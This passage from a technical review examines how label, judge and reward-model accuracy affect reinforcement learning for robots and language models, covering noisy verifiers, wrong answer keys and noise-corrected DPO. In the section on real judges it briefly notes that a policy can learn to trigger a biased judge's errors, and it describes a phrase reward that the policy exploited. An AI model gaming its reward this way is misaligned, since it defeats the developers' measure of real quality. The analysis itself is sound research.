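If a robot had ten moves left and needs nine after making one, its progress is normal and the advantage is 0. If it needs only eight, the advantage is +1. If it drops the object and needs fourteen, the advantage is −5. On a real robot putting blocks into a bucket, the estimated value fell sharply when a block slipped from the gripper and rose again when the robot recovered, which would not have happened if the model had only learned to count elapsed time.

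Qing and colleagues added a weighted version of this advantage to the one GRPO computes from success or failure. Average success on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks, was 99.1%, against 97.1% for GRPO with the same training budget. On four harder two-armed tasks from another benchmark, success was 92%, against 79% for GRPO. The larger gain on the harder tasks fits the idea that step scores matter most when success is rare.

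### Training with "good" and "bad" tags

Robot developers often have large collections of recordings that mix good and bad behaviour. They could keep only the good parts, as Zhong and colleagues did using GPT-4's judgments, or keep everything and label the good and bad parts for the policy. In *π\*0.6* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence gives its robot policy an extra input that records whether an action's estimated advantage was high or low. The policy learns to imitate both kinds of action, each paired with its label. When the robot is deployed, the policy always receives the "high" label. Physical Intelligence used the method for tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso.

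This approach lets developers use demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections in the same training run, and the policy also learns from examples of what not to do. But the tag reduces the advantage to a single bit, which records only whether each action falls above or below the threshold.

*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual way to produce tags is fragile. A model scores progress at two moments 50 frames apart, a program subtracts the scores, and a threshold turns the difference into "good" or "bad". If each score has an independent error of 0.05, the difference has an error of about 0.07. At 30 frames per second, 50 frames last less than two seconds, and the real progress in that time may well be smaller than the error.

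Wang, Qiu and colleagues instead trained a model to predict the tag directly from the two images. During training, a pair counted as good if the second image came more than 30 frames after the first. They compared this approach with imitations of two earlier methods on two real tasks, stacking bowls and hanging a key on a hook. Each policy learned from 100 ordinary recordings and 100 that contained deliberate mistakes and recoveries.

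| | Good frames tagged good (bowls / key) | "Good" tags that were right (bowls / key) | Success in 30 trials (bowls / key) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags, imitate everything | – | – | 50% / 3% |
| Threshold on progress, as in π\*0.6 | 71% / 86% | 98% / 91% | 50% / 27% |
| Threshold on progress within each stage | 71% / 76% | 98% / 93% | 57% / 33% |
| Direct prediction | 79% / 89% | 98% / 91% | 70% / 40% |
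| Direct prediction, tag fed into the action network | same | same | 90% / 57% |

The last row differs from the row above it only in that the policy receives the same tags in every layer of the network that produces its movements, instead of as a phrase in its instructions. That change raised success by about 20 points on each task, roughly as much as better tags did on the bowls. So a poor training result doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, because the policy may have failed to use accurate ones.

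With 30 trials, each success rate has a standard error of up to 9 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The tag accuracies also don't include the false positive rate. A model that tagged every frame as good would score 100% in the first column and, if bad frames were rare, nearly as high in the second.

### Do more accurate scores train better robots?

The most direct evidence comes from *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026). Its models take a video of a whole attempt and give the result one score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect), rather than scoring each step.

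They first compared kinds of reward in a simulator. Robot policies trained with a model that gave grades did nearly as well as those trained with the true reward, while policies trained with a model that predicted only success or failure did much worse. They then took reward models from various stages of training, measured the error in each one's grades on recorded attempts, and used each to train policies on three tasks. More accurate reward models produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

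Next, they tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos of 14 kinds of real robot, with grades that people had checked. Public datasets contain mostly successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing a video with a different instruction or cutting it short. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when paired with the instruction to clean the pot. They also trained two models of their own on about 45,000 such examples.

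| Model | Average error, in grades |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last of 22) | 1.61 |

The errors behind these averages vary widely. GPT-5 was off by 0.28 of a grade on one set of videos and 1.37 on another. Newer models would probably do better overall, but a single average would be just as poor a guide to their accuracy on any one robot.

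Two of the models then supplied rewards for training a real robot arm, with a person's verdicts for comparison:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate model trained the better policies, as in the simulator. But the comparison covers only two models, with 20 trials per task, and a difference of a quarter of a grade seems too small to explain the gap between 10% and 50%. Average error includes mistakes that don't affect training. A model that grades every attempt one level too high has an error of about 1 but still ranks attempts correctly, while a model with a smaller error might confuse the robot's near misses with its successes.

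Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that a model's usefulness depends on how it is used. They used RoboReward 8B, the most accurate of the 22 models, to score progress during an attempt, which it hadn't been trained to do. The success rate fell from 55.6% to 53.4%, a difference within the noise.

They also used progress scores to choose which of its own attempts a real robot should imitate. They compared Qwen3-VL before and after training it on videos. Each figure comes from 60 trials.

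| Task | Before imitation | Scores from the original Qwen3-VL | Scores from the trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue out of a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The original model's scores were the best of all on the tissue task but worse than having no scores on the drawer task, although the prompt and method of choosing attempts were the same. Testing the model only on the tissue task would not have revealed the problem with the drawer.

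## How accurate must a right-or-wrong label be?

If a policy gets 90% of its answers wrong, a judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but the policy learns nothing from its labels. A less accurate judge can be more useful. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that a language model judging answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. If nine in ten answers were wrong, this judge would be only 68% accurate, but it would still be more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

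This problem affects published benchmarks too. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models can tell whether an answer matches a reference answer. In the harder part, 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 70.9%. Of the 21 general-purpose models prompted as judges, 12 scored lower. These cases are unusually difficult, as Yan and colleagues chose them because five of the 21 models had disagreed about them.

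If g is the share of right answers, then

accuracy = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − FPR).

A judge's accuracy can therefore change as the policy improves, even if its true and false positive rates stay the same. Accuracy determines Youden's index J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, only when g is one half. J is then 2 × accuracy − 1, so 75% accuracy means a J of 0.5.

### The sign of J decides the direction

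Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how GRPO changes a policy when the judge's errors are random. Take a single question, and let p be the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. A right answer earns a reward of 1 with probability TPR, and a wrong answer earns it with probability FPR. The average reward is

q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR = TPR − J × p.

GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the average advantages are

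right answers: (TPR − q) ÷ σ = J × p ÷ σ

wrong answers: (FPR − q) ÷ σ = −J × (1 − p) ÷ σ.

The gap between them is J/σ. With a positive J, right answers get the higher advantage on average, however many individual labels are wrong.

The speed of learning also depends on p. Rad and colleagues describe the policy by a number z, with p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). An update changes z in proportion to p(1 − p) times the gap, because training needs both right and wrong answers to compare. A small change in z then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying these together, with η for the learning rate, gives the equation of motion:

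rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)².

If J is positive, wrong answers become steadily rarer. If J is zero, the policy drifts only because of random variation in the samples. If J is negative, wrong answers become more common until the policy gives almost nothing else.

The equation also shows why the policy needs some right answers to start with. If it never answers correctly, p is 1 and the rate of change is zero, however good the judge is. With a perfect judge, learning is fastest on questions the policy gets right half the time, and about 130 times slower on questions it gets right 1% of the time.

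Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect the speed of learning but not its eventual outcome, as long as J is positive. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. But σ also depends on the judge's errors. For the maths judge above, whose J is 0.838 − 0.336 = 0.50, the equation gives 51% of the learning speed with a perfect judge on a question that the policy gets right half the time. This falls to 31% if the policy is right one time in ten, and to 15% if it is right one time in fifty. Noisy labels therefore slow learning proportionally more on hard questions, where it is slow even with perfect labels.

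Rad and colleagues extend the result to questions with many kinds of right and wrong answer. The sign of J still determines whether training moves the policy toward right answers or wrong ones. Among the right answers, the kind that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others, so the policy loses variety even with perfect labels.

When training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting model, as RLHF normally does, noisier labels lower the final accuracy as well as slowing learning. The policy settles where the effects of the rewards and the penalty balance, and noisier labels weaken the effect of the rewards.

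### Flipping the results of code tests

Rad and colleagues checked the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. A program ran each solution against unit tests and then changed some of the verdicts at random. The training did not penalize the model for moving away from its starting version. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems on the first try. Each result below is an average of five training runs.

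| J | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | New problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J, but the speed of change matches its size less well. With a J of −0.1, the model lost nearly all of its ability in the time it took to gain two or three points with a J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers. The training software gives no reward to answers that exceed the length limit, even those that were heading towards a right answer, which would have lowered J further.

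The two judges with a J of 0.3 also led to different results, and the one whose only errors were false negatives (rejecting right answers) did better. Rad and colleagues relate this to their analysis of late training. In that analysis, the share of wrong answers after training time t falls in proportion to 1/t² if the judge never rejects a right answer, but only 1/t if it sometimes does. This analysis, however, would favour the other judge.

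Conditions early in training explain the result better. Most answers are wrong at that stage, so a judge that accepts 70% of wrong answers makes the rewards vary a lot for reasons unrelated to quality, and σ is large. With 12.8% of answers right, J/σ is 1.56 for the judge that makes only false negatives and 0.68 for the one that makes only false positives. This explanation is incomplete, because the judge with a J of 0.7 starts at 1.54, almost the same as the false-negative judge, yet did clearly better than both. The equation assumes large groups, but the experiment used groups of eight. A judge that accepts 30% of right answers and no wrong ones would often reject all eight, leaving nothing to learn from.

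The experiment ended after two passes through the problems, too early to show whether noisy labels eventually lead to the same accuracy as clean ones. By then, the better policy with a J of 0.3 had gained 3.2 points, compared with 8.0 for clean labels.

### Filtering has the same threshold

Filtered imitation, which Zhong and colleagues used in the kitchen, has no advantages or standard deviations, but the threshold is the same. If a share g of the raw answers is good, the share among the answers the filter keeps is

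g × TPR ÷ [g × TPR + (1 − g) × FPR].

This is greater than g exactly when TPR is greater than the expression in square brackets, which is a weighted average of TPR and FPR. So the kept data are better than the raw data exactly when TPR is greater than FPR.

Above the threshold, the quality of the kept data depends on the ratio of TPR to FPR, not their difference. Filtering multiplies the ratio of good to bad answers by TPR/FPR, which is about 2.5 for the maths judge. If 20% of the raw answers are good, filtering raises their share to 38%. If the policy then produced answers of that quality and the judge's error rates stayed the same, a second round would raise the share to 61% and a third to about 80%.

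The table applies the formula to some measured error rates. The figures for GPT 5.4 come from Davidson and colleagues, and the others come from Gupta and Joshi.

| Labeller | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | J | Good answers after filtering, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 89.6% | 0.90 | 100% |
| GPT 5.4 on basketball scores | 12% | 80% | 0.68 | 63% |
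| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths | 2.0% | 60.8% | 0.59 | 88% |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 83.8% | 0.50 | 38% |

AceMath-7B-RM has a lower J than GPT 5.4 but would produce a much cleaner dataset, because it accepts so few wrong answers. The wrong answers it was tested on were artificial corruptions, though, and real mistakes may be harder to spot. A strict filter also discards many good answers.

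Rejecting right answers does little harm if the policy can easily produce more, unless the rejected answers are mostly of one kind. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest. Filtering with this judge would tilt the data towards easy problems.

### Random flips on a limited budget

In later experiments, policies tolerated much more noise than Rad and colleagues' results suggest, at least when the noise took a favorable form. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple Python problems. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution's reward was the share of unit tests it passed. With a chosen probability ε, they then reversed every test result for all 16 solutions together. This gives a TPR of 1 − ε and an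 FPR of ε, so J = 1 − 2ε.

Before training, the model averaged 0.487 on 90 other problems. The scores below are averages of two fixed checkpoints late in training, over three to six runs.

| Groups flipped | J | Score | Change from clean labels, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
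| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Plesner and colleagues explicitly reject a general tolerance threshold, so this result doesn't justify using labels that are 20% wrong. The intervals include losses of almost 3 points when 20% of labels are flipped, and they don't cover the uncertainty from testing on only 90 problems.

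The set-up also made label errors less harmful. The policy trained on each problem about 33 times on average, with new random flips each time, so the errors had many chances to cancel out. Rad and colleagues' policy trained on each problem only twice. The program also never flipped the penalty for leaving out the code, so even at a 50% flip rate the policy could learn to present its answer properly. Plesner and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from that.

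Flipping every label in a group is also a mild error. It reverses the sign of each GRPO advantage, and so the ranking within the group, but if groups are flipped with probability ε, the advantages are on average 1 − 2ε times the clean ones. If all 16 solutions fail, a group flip marks them all as successes, and every advantage is zero either way. If each label is instead flipped independently with 10% probability, at least one failure is marked as a success in 81% of such groups. When exactly one is, it gets an advantage of +3.9, so training strongly reinforces a bad solution picked at random.

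In the experiment, flipping the labels of whole groups at a 10% rate left Qwen3 8B with a final score of 0.883, compared with 0.884 for clean labels. Flipping labels on individual solutions at the same rate gave 0.863, and flipping individual test results gave 0.852. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar pattern. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, but they suggest that J isn't enough to predict the result of a short training run.

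*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view of individual label flips. It argues that they only make correct rewards rarer, which slows learning but barely affects final performance. Both claims could be true, since slower learning lowers the score if training stops early.

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 maths problems and flipped the rewards for some of the questions, always flipping all four answers to a question together. With clean rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. The peak was 72.02% when they flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and training collapsed when they flipped them for 50%.

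Other models have been less robust. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in the same study at 30% flips, even though J is still 0.4 at that rate and the equation predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning. Gupta and Joshi also cite *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2025), where random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the noise. That study used a fixed number of passes through the data and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, both of which should make noise more harmful.

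### When the answer key is wrong

An error in an answer key is the same every time the question is graded, so random flips model it poorly. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied this case. Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time and other wrong answers 20% of the time. If the key contains that common wrong answer, TPR is 0, FPR is 50/70 = 0.71 and J is −0.71. Each pass through the question then trains the policy to repeat its most common mistake. J can be negative for some questions even when the dataset's average J is well above zero.

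Zhu and Kang built their wrong answer keys from the mistakes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they later trained. They started from an existing dataset of supposedly wrong answers, but found that 8 of the first 20 they checked were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had marked a right answer wrong because it was written in a different form. They then checked the whole dataset with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and human reviewers, removed 16.4% of it, and kept 12,769 questions with wrong keys.

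Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answer keys increased. It was 1.5 points lower than with clean data when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. On MATH-500 alone, the loss with all keys wrong was 9.0 points. Policies trained on the wrong keys earned rewards 149% higher on average than those trained on the right ones, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. Their answers also became less varied, so they had less chance of finding the right ones.

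Some learning can continue even when half the answer keys are wrong, because a wrong key accepts only one of the wrong answers to a question, while a flipped reward accepts them all. If half the keys are wrong and each wrong key matches 30% of the policy's wrong answers, the true positive rate (TPR) is 0.50 and the false positive rate (FPR) is 0.15, so the average J (TPR minus FPR) is 0.35.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the related point that a label affects training only if the policy can produce an answer that matches it. A wrong key that the policy never matches should therefore only waste a question. But when Zhu and Kang used random keys, such as whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. One possible reason is that GRPO gives a large advantage to a rare success, so an occasional chance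 match could do a lot of damage.

Human-written answer keys can be wrong as often as AI labels. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the originals. A developer who compares AI labels with an unchecked human answer key may therefore be measuring errors in both.

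### Majority votes as an answer key

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) samples many answers to each question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the answers that match it, so it needs no answer key. Even when the most common answer is right on only 37% of questions, 92% of the rewards can be right.

Suppose on the other 63% of questions, the most common answer makes up 10% of the samples, the right answer 3%, and many different wrong answers the remaining 87%. Grading against the wrong key mistakenly accepts the most common answer and mistakenly rejects the right one, but it correctly rejects the remaining 87%. About 8% of all rewards are therefore wrong (63% × 13%), and 92% are right.

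Accuracy is misleading here too. On those 63% of questions, the policy never earns a reward for the right answer, so TPR is 0 and J is about −0.10. Training makes the most common mistake more common, even though 87% of the rewards on these questions are right.

The policy can still improve overall because, on the 37% of questions where its most common answer is correct, it learns to give that answer consistently. If what it learned on one question had no effect on the others, its accuracy would level off at 37%. Accuracy can rise further only if what the policy learns on those questions also corrects its most common answer to some of the others.

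### Gains that don't come from the labels

Some models improve even when the labels contain no useful information, which complicates all of these tests. According to Zhu and Kang, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the best-known case, reported gains of up to 24 points on MATH-500 with labels that were supposed to be entirely wrong. Other work found that some Qwen models improved with random rewards. A random reward has a J of zero, so under Rad and colleagues' theory these models shouldn't have improved.

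Zhu and Kang attribute the wrong-label result partly to the fact that some of the labels were correct. After they removed these, which made up 16.4% of the dataset, the model did about as well as when it was rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. It had learned the expected format, or to use skills it already had. Training with their random answer keys led to a collapse, but this doesn't settle the dispute about random rewards, because a random key marks almost every answer wrong, while a coin toss marks half of them right.

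Lv and colleagues found a similar effect with a reward that didn't depend on whether the answer was correct. The policy earned 0.025 for each use of one of 40 phrases, such as "First I need to", up to 1. Its accuracy on MATH-500 reached 70.21%, but later fell because the policy kept revisiting its earlier reasoning until it ran out of space for the answer. They conclude that the model had mostly learned to reason before reinforcement learning, and that the rewards only brought out this ability.

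The training algorithm can also contribute. GRPO and PPO clip each update, which removes the incentive to change an answer's probability beyond a set limit. Plesner and colleagues show that when all the labels in a group are flipped together with 50% probability, the average update to the policy is zero within the limits but not beyond them, so a reward with no information can still affect what the policy learns.

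This makes the result with 40% flips much less impressive. That policy kept nearly all of the improvement over the untrained model, but the phrase reward reached 70.21% without any information about correctness. Correct labels therefore added at most about 5.6 points, and the policy with 40% flips got only about a third of that. This is a rough calculation from peak scores, and Lv and colleagues chose the phrases from the answers of a model trained with clean rewards. The calculation still shows why a test of noisy labels should include an uninformative reward for comparison. Rad and colleagues included one in their code experiment, where a reward with a J of zero improved the model by only 0.6 points.

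### Judges with real errors

Real judges don't make random errors, so experiments with them are the more important test. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on maths problems, using five different judges that compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. Four were language models, and the fifth, math-verify, is a program that checks whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. The main part of VerifyBench contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so each judge's J can be calculated from its accuracy.

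| Judge | Accuracy with the reference answer | J | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | 55.4% |
| math-verify | 67.0% | 0.34 | – |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | 62.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | 74.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | – |

Training with the two most accurate judges clearly improved results on other maths tests, but Yan and colleagues report that weaker judges could make the policy worse. Every J in the table is positive, so all five judges should have helped if their errors had been random. Yan and colleagues attribute the harm to bias in the weaker judges' rewards. When a judge's errors depend on what an answer looks like, a policy can learn to trigger them.

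A judge may not need 92% accuracy. Yan and colleagues tested no judge between 81% and 92%, and the five they tested differ in more than accuracy. The benchmark's mix of questions also differs from the training data's. Math-verify scores 85.6% on numerical answers, with a J of 0.71, but only 51.6% on answers in words, which matter little when the policy is training on maths problems.

Plesner and colleagues also had two language models judge code by reading each program and predicting whether it would pass each unit test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's final score was 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached with real test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the code that passed the real tests, but the smaller judge's approvals were less often correct. This may be partly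 because the policy trained with the smaller judge wrote worse code, which gave that judge more chances to approve something wrong. The researchers did only one training run with each judge.

The last column of the VerifyBench table, which shows results without a reference answer, is the most relevant to replacing oracle labels, because a reference answer is itself an oracle label. Without one, Qwen3 4B's J falls from 0.84 to 0.49. Qwen3 32B's J falls from 0.92 to 0.58, and its accuracy from 95.8% to 78.9%. Today's best models would probably do better, but they also have to judge harder questions.

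A judge's J can also fall during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Its J on the strong model's answers was therefore at most 0.17, even if it accepted every right answer. A developer who measured J only at the start of training could miss most of this decline.

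## How accurate must a preference label be?

The flip rate ε is the share of preference labels that random errors reverse. Suppose people would prefer summary A to summary B 70% of the time, and a labeller then reverses 20% of their verdicts at random. A now wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. In general, if p is the true share of verdicts for A and q is the share in the data,

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

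Flips multiply each preference probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that a policy trained with DPO on such data learns the preference q instead of p, even under ideal conditions. The order of the answers stays the same as long as ε is below one half, just as right-or-wrong labels still favour correct answers as long as J is above zero.

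Flipped labels also compress the scores that a reward model learns. If people prefer one answer 90% of the time and another 99% of the time, each against the same alternative, the true score gaps are 2.2 and 4.6. Flipping 20% of the labels shrinks these gaps to 1.05 and 1.35, and no gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

### How many noisy labels replace a clean one?

With n independent labels on one pair, the share favouring A has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). Randomly flipping each label with probability ε multiplies the distance between that share and 50% by 1 − 2ε on average, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect the preference equally well.

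The last column of this table uses Lee, Phatale and colleagues' estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label costs $0.67.

| Accuracy | 1 − 2ε | Labels needed to replace one clean label | Cost at $0.06 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.6 | $0.09 |
| 78% | 0.56 | 3.2 | $0.19 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 6.3 | $0.38 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 100 | $6.00 |

At these prices, AI labels that are 65% accurate give as much information per dollar as perfect human labels. If the human labels are wrong 11% of the time, as the disagreement on MT-Bench suggested, the break-even accuracy falls to about 62%. AI labels that are 55% accurate give less information per dollar than human labels in either case.

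The 78% in the table is also PaLM 2 L's rate of agreement with human labels on summaries, which isn't quite the same as its accuracy. If the human labels were wrong 10% of the time, and the model and the human labelers made errors independently, 78% agreement would mean the model was right 85% of the time, and two of its labels would replace one clean label.

The formula holds for close pairs, which need the most labels. If people prefer A to B only 55% of the time, a majority vote needs about 380 clean labels to be right 97.5% of the time, or about 1,220 if 22% of the labels are flipped. If they prefer A 90% of the time, the same calculation gives about 2 clean labels, or about 15 with the same share flipped. The ratio is larger, but 15 labels is still few.

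Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, find the same factor for training a whole policy. They prove an upper limit on how far a policy trained with their corrected loss falls short of the best one. When a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, keeping that limit the same takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many preference pairs as with clean labels. The proof assumes random flips at a known rate, a simple class of policies, and a starting policy whose answers are varied enough.

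### Errors that repeat

Collecting more labels doesn't help if the errors repeat across similar pairs. Suppose a judge always prefers the longer answer, and the longer answer is worse in 22% of pairs. Its overall accuracy is 78%, but on those pairs its error rate ε is 1, so 1 − 2ε is −1.

Errors that are only partly shared between labels also limit how much extra labels help. If the errors in any two labels have a correlation of 0.1, 100 labels reduce the noise only as much as about 9 independent ones would, and no number of labels can reduce it more than 10 independent ones would. Judges do share errors across pairs, so the price comparison above is a best case for the AI labels.

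### Flipping the labels of a language model's answers

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of noise by letting a reward model with 11 billion parameters play the part of the true standard. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers written by a much smaller policy (770 million parameters), and the researchers corrupted the labels in one of three ways:

- Random noise flips every pair with the same probability.
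- Stochastic noise flips close pairs more often than clear ones.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each answer's score before comparing them.

The policy was then trained on the labels with DPO. The gold model compared the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's on summaries and helpful dialogue.

Adding 10 points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was beyond 40%. The policy won more than half of the comparisons at 45% noise, but fewer than half at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

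The formula predicts a curve of roughly this shape. Going from 10% to 20% noise raises the number of labels needed from 1.6 to 2.8 times the number needed without noise. Going from 30% to 40% raises it from 6.3 to 25 times, and at 45% it reaches 100 times. A dataset of fixed size is much more likely to remain large enough after the first increase than after the others. But the result at 45% doesn't justify using such noisy labels, because a win rate just above 50% only means that training did slightly more good than harm.

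At the same noise rate, the three kinds of noise did similar damage, but Gao and colleagues could remove some more easily than others. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in score improved the results under stochastic and Gaussian noise, even when it discarded more than half the data. It didn't help with random noise, which affects clear pairs as often as close ones. However, the filter used the gold model's scores, and a developer who had those wouldn't need noisy labels. Stronger regularization, such as a larger penalty for moving away from the starting policy, generally didn't help.

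All three kinds of noise leave out an important possibility, that the labeller consistently prefers the worse answer on some recognisable type of pair.

### Correcting the loss for random flips

If developers know the flip rate, they can correct for it. Let L(A,B) be the ordinary DPO loss when the label says that A beat B. Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

L_robust(A,B) = [(1 − ε) L(A,B) − ε L(B,A)] ÷ (1 − 2ε).

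Suppose A really is better. The label says so with probability 1 − ε and says the opposite with probability ε. In the average over both cases, the terms in L(B,A) cancel, and what remains is

[(1 − ε)² − ε²] ÷ (1 − 2ε) × L(A,B) = L(A,B).

Suppose the policy currently gives the correct label a probability of 0.7, and ε is 0.2. The clean loss is 0.36. The corrected loss is 0.07 when the label is right and 1.49 when it is wrong, which averages to 0.36. Without the correction, the average would be 0.53.

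Label smoothing, a common alternative, does nearly the opposite. It treats each label as only 1 − ε certain, which further weakens preferences that the flips have already weakened. With 40% flips, a preference that everyone shares appears in the data as 60%, and smoothing with ε = 0.4 reduces it to 52%.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the true labels and scored the results, with 1 being the best.

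| Training method | Clean labels | 40% flipped, ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

By the formula, a 40% flip rate requires 25 times as many labels, yet the corrected DPO did as well as DPO on clean labels with the same 10,000 pairs. The task was probably easy enough to need far fewer than 10,000 clean pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues had also removed pairs with similar scores, and they knew the flip rate because they had chosen it.

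The flip rate in the real dialogue data was unknown, and an assumed rate of 10% worked best of the four tried. At that rate, the corrected loss had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, by 2.1 points for GPT-2 Large and 5.4 points for Llama 2 7B.

The correction has a weakness when data are scarce. For a single pair, the corrected loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the policy agrees more strongly with the label, even if the label is wrong. Only other pairs whose labels push the policy in the opposite direction can stop this. The correction also can't remove systematic errors, because it assumes the same flip rate for every pair.

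Other methods avoid estimating ε. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives a pair less weight when its label contradicts the policy's current preference. At one setting, a label to which the policy assigns 90% probability counts nine times as much as one to which it assigns 10%. Liang and colleagues also reduce the weight of such pairs and discard those with the highest loss. With 40% of labels flipped, their method's win rate fell by at most 4%.

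Both methods treat a surprising label as probably wrong. But a correct label is also surprising if it contradicts one of the policy's mistakes, and those labels matter most for training. Liang and colleagues show that the two are hard to tell apart with ordinary DPO. If 30% of labels are flipped and people prefer the better answer only 60% of the time, the policy's preferences must be within 4 points of their final values before its loss reliably separates wrong labels from right ones.

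### Robots with a scripted teacher

In simulated robotics, researchers can create preference labels with a *scripted teacher*, a program that compares two stretches of behaviour by their true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) adds human-like faults to such a program. One version flips 10% of its labels. Others skip pairs in which both stretches are poor, declare ties, or give most weight to the end of each stretch.

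Agents learned fairly well when the labels were correct, including when the teacher skipped pairs or declared ties. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, teachers that did either were more useful than the perfect one. Agents often did poorly when labels could be wrong, and label smoothing didn't help.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tests two algorithms on a robot arm that has to press a button. One is PEBBLE, a standard algorithm for learning from preferences. The other is the paper's own version, RIME, which drops labels that strongly contradict the reward model and reverses a label if the reward model gives it less than a 1 in 1,000 chance. With a perfect teacher, both algorithms succeeded every time.

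| Labels flipped | Number of labels | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 93% | 99.9% |
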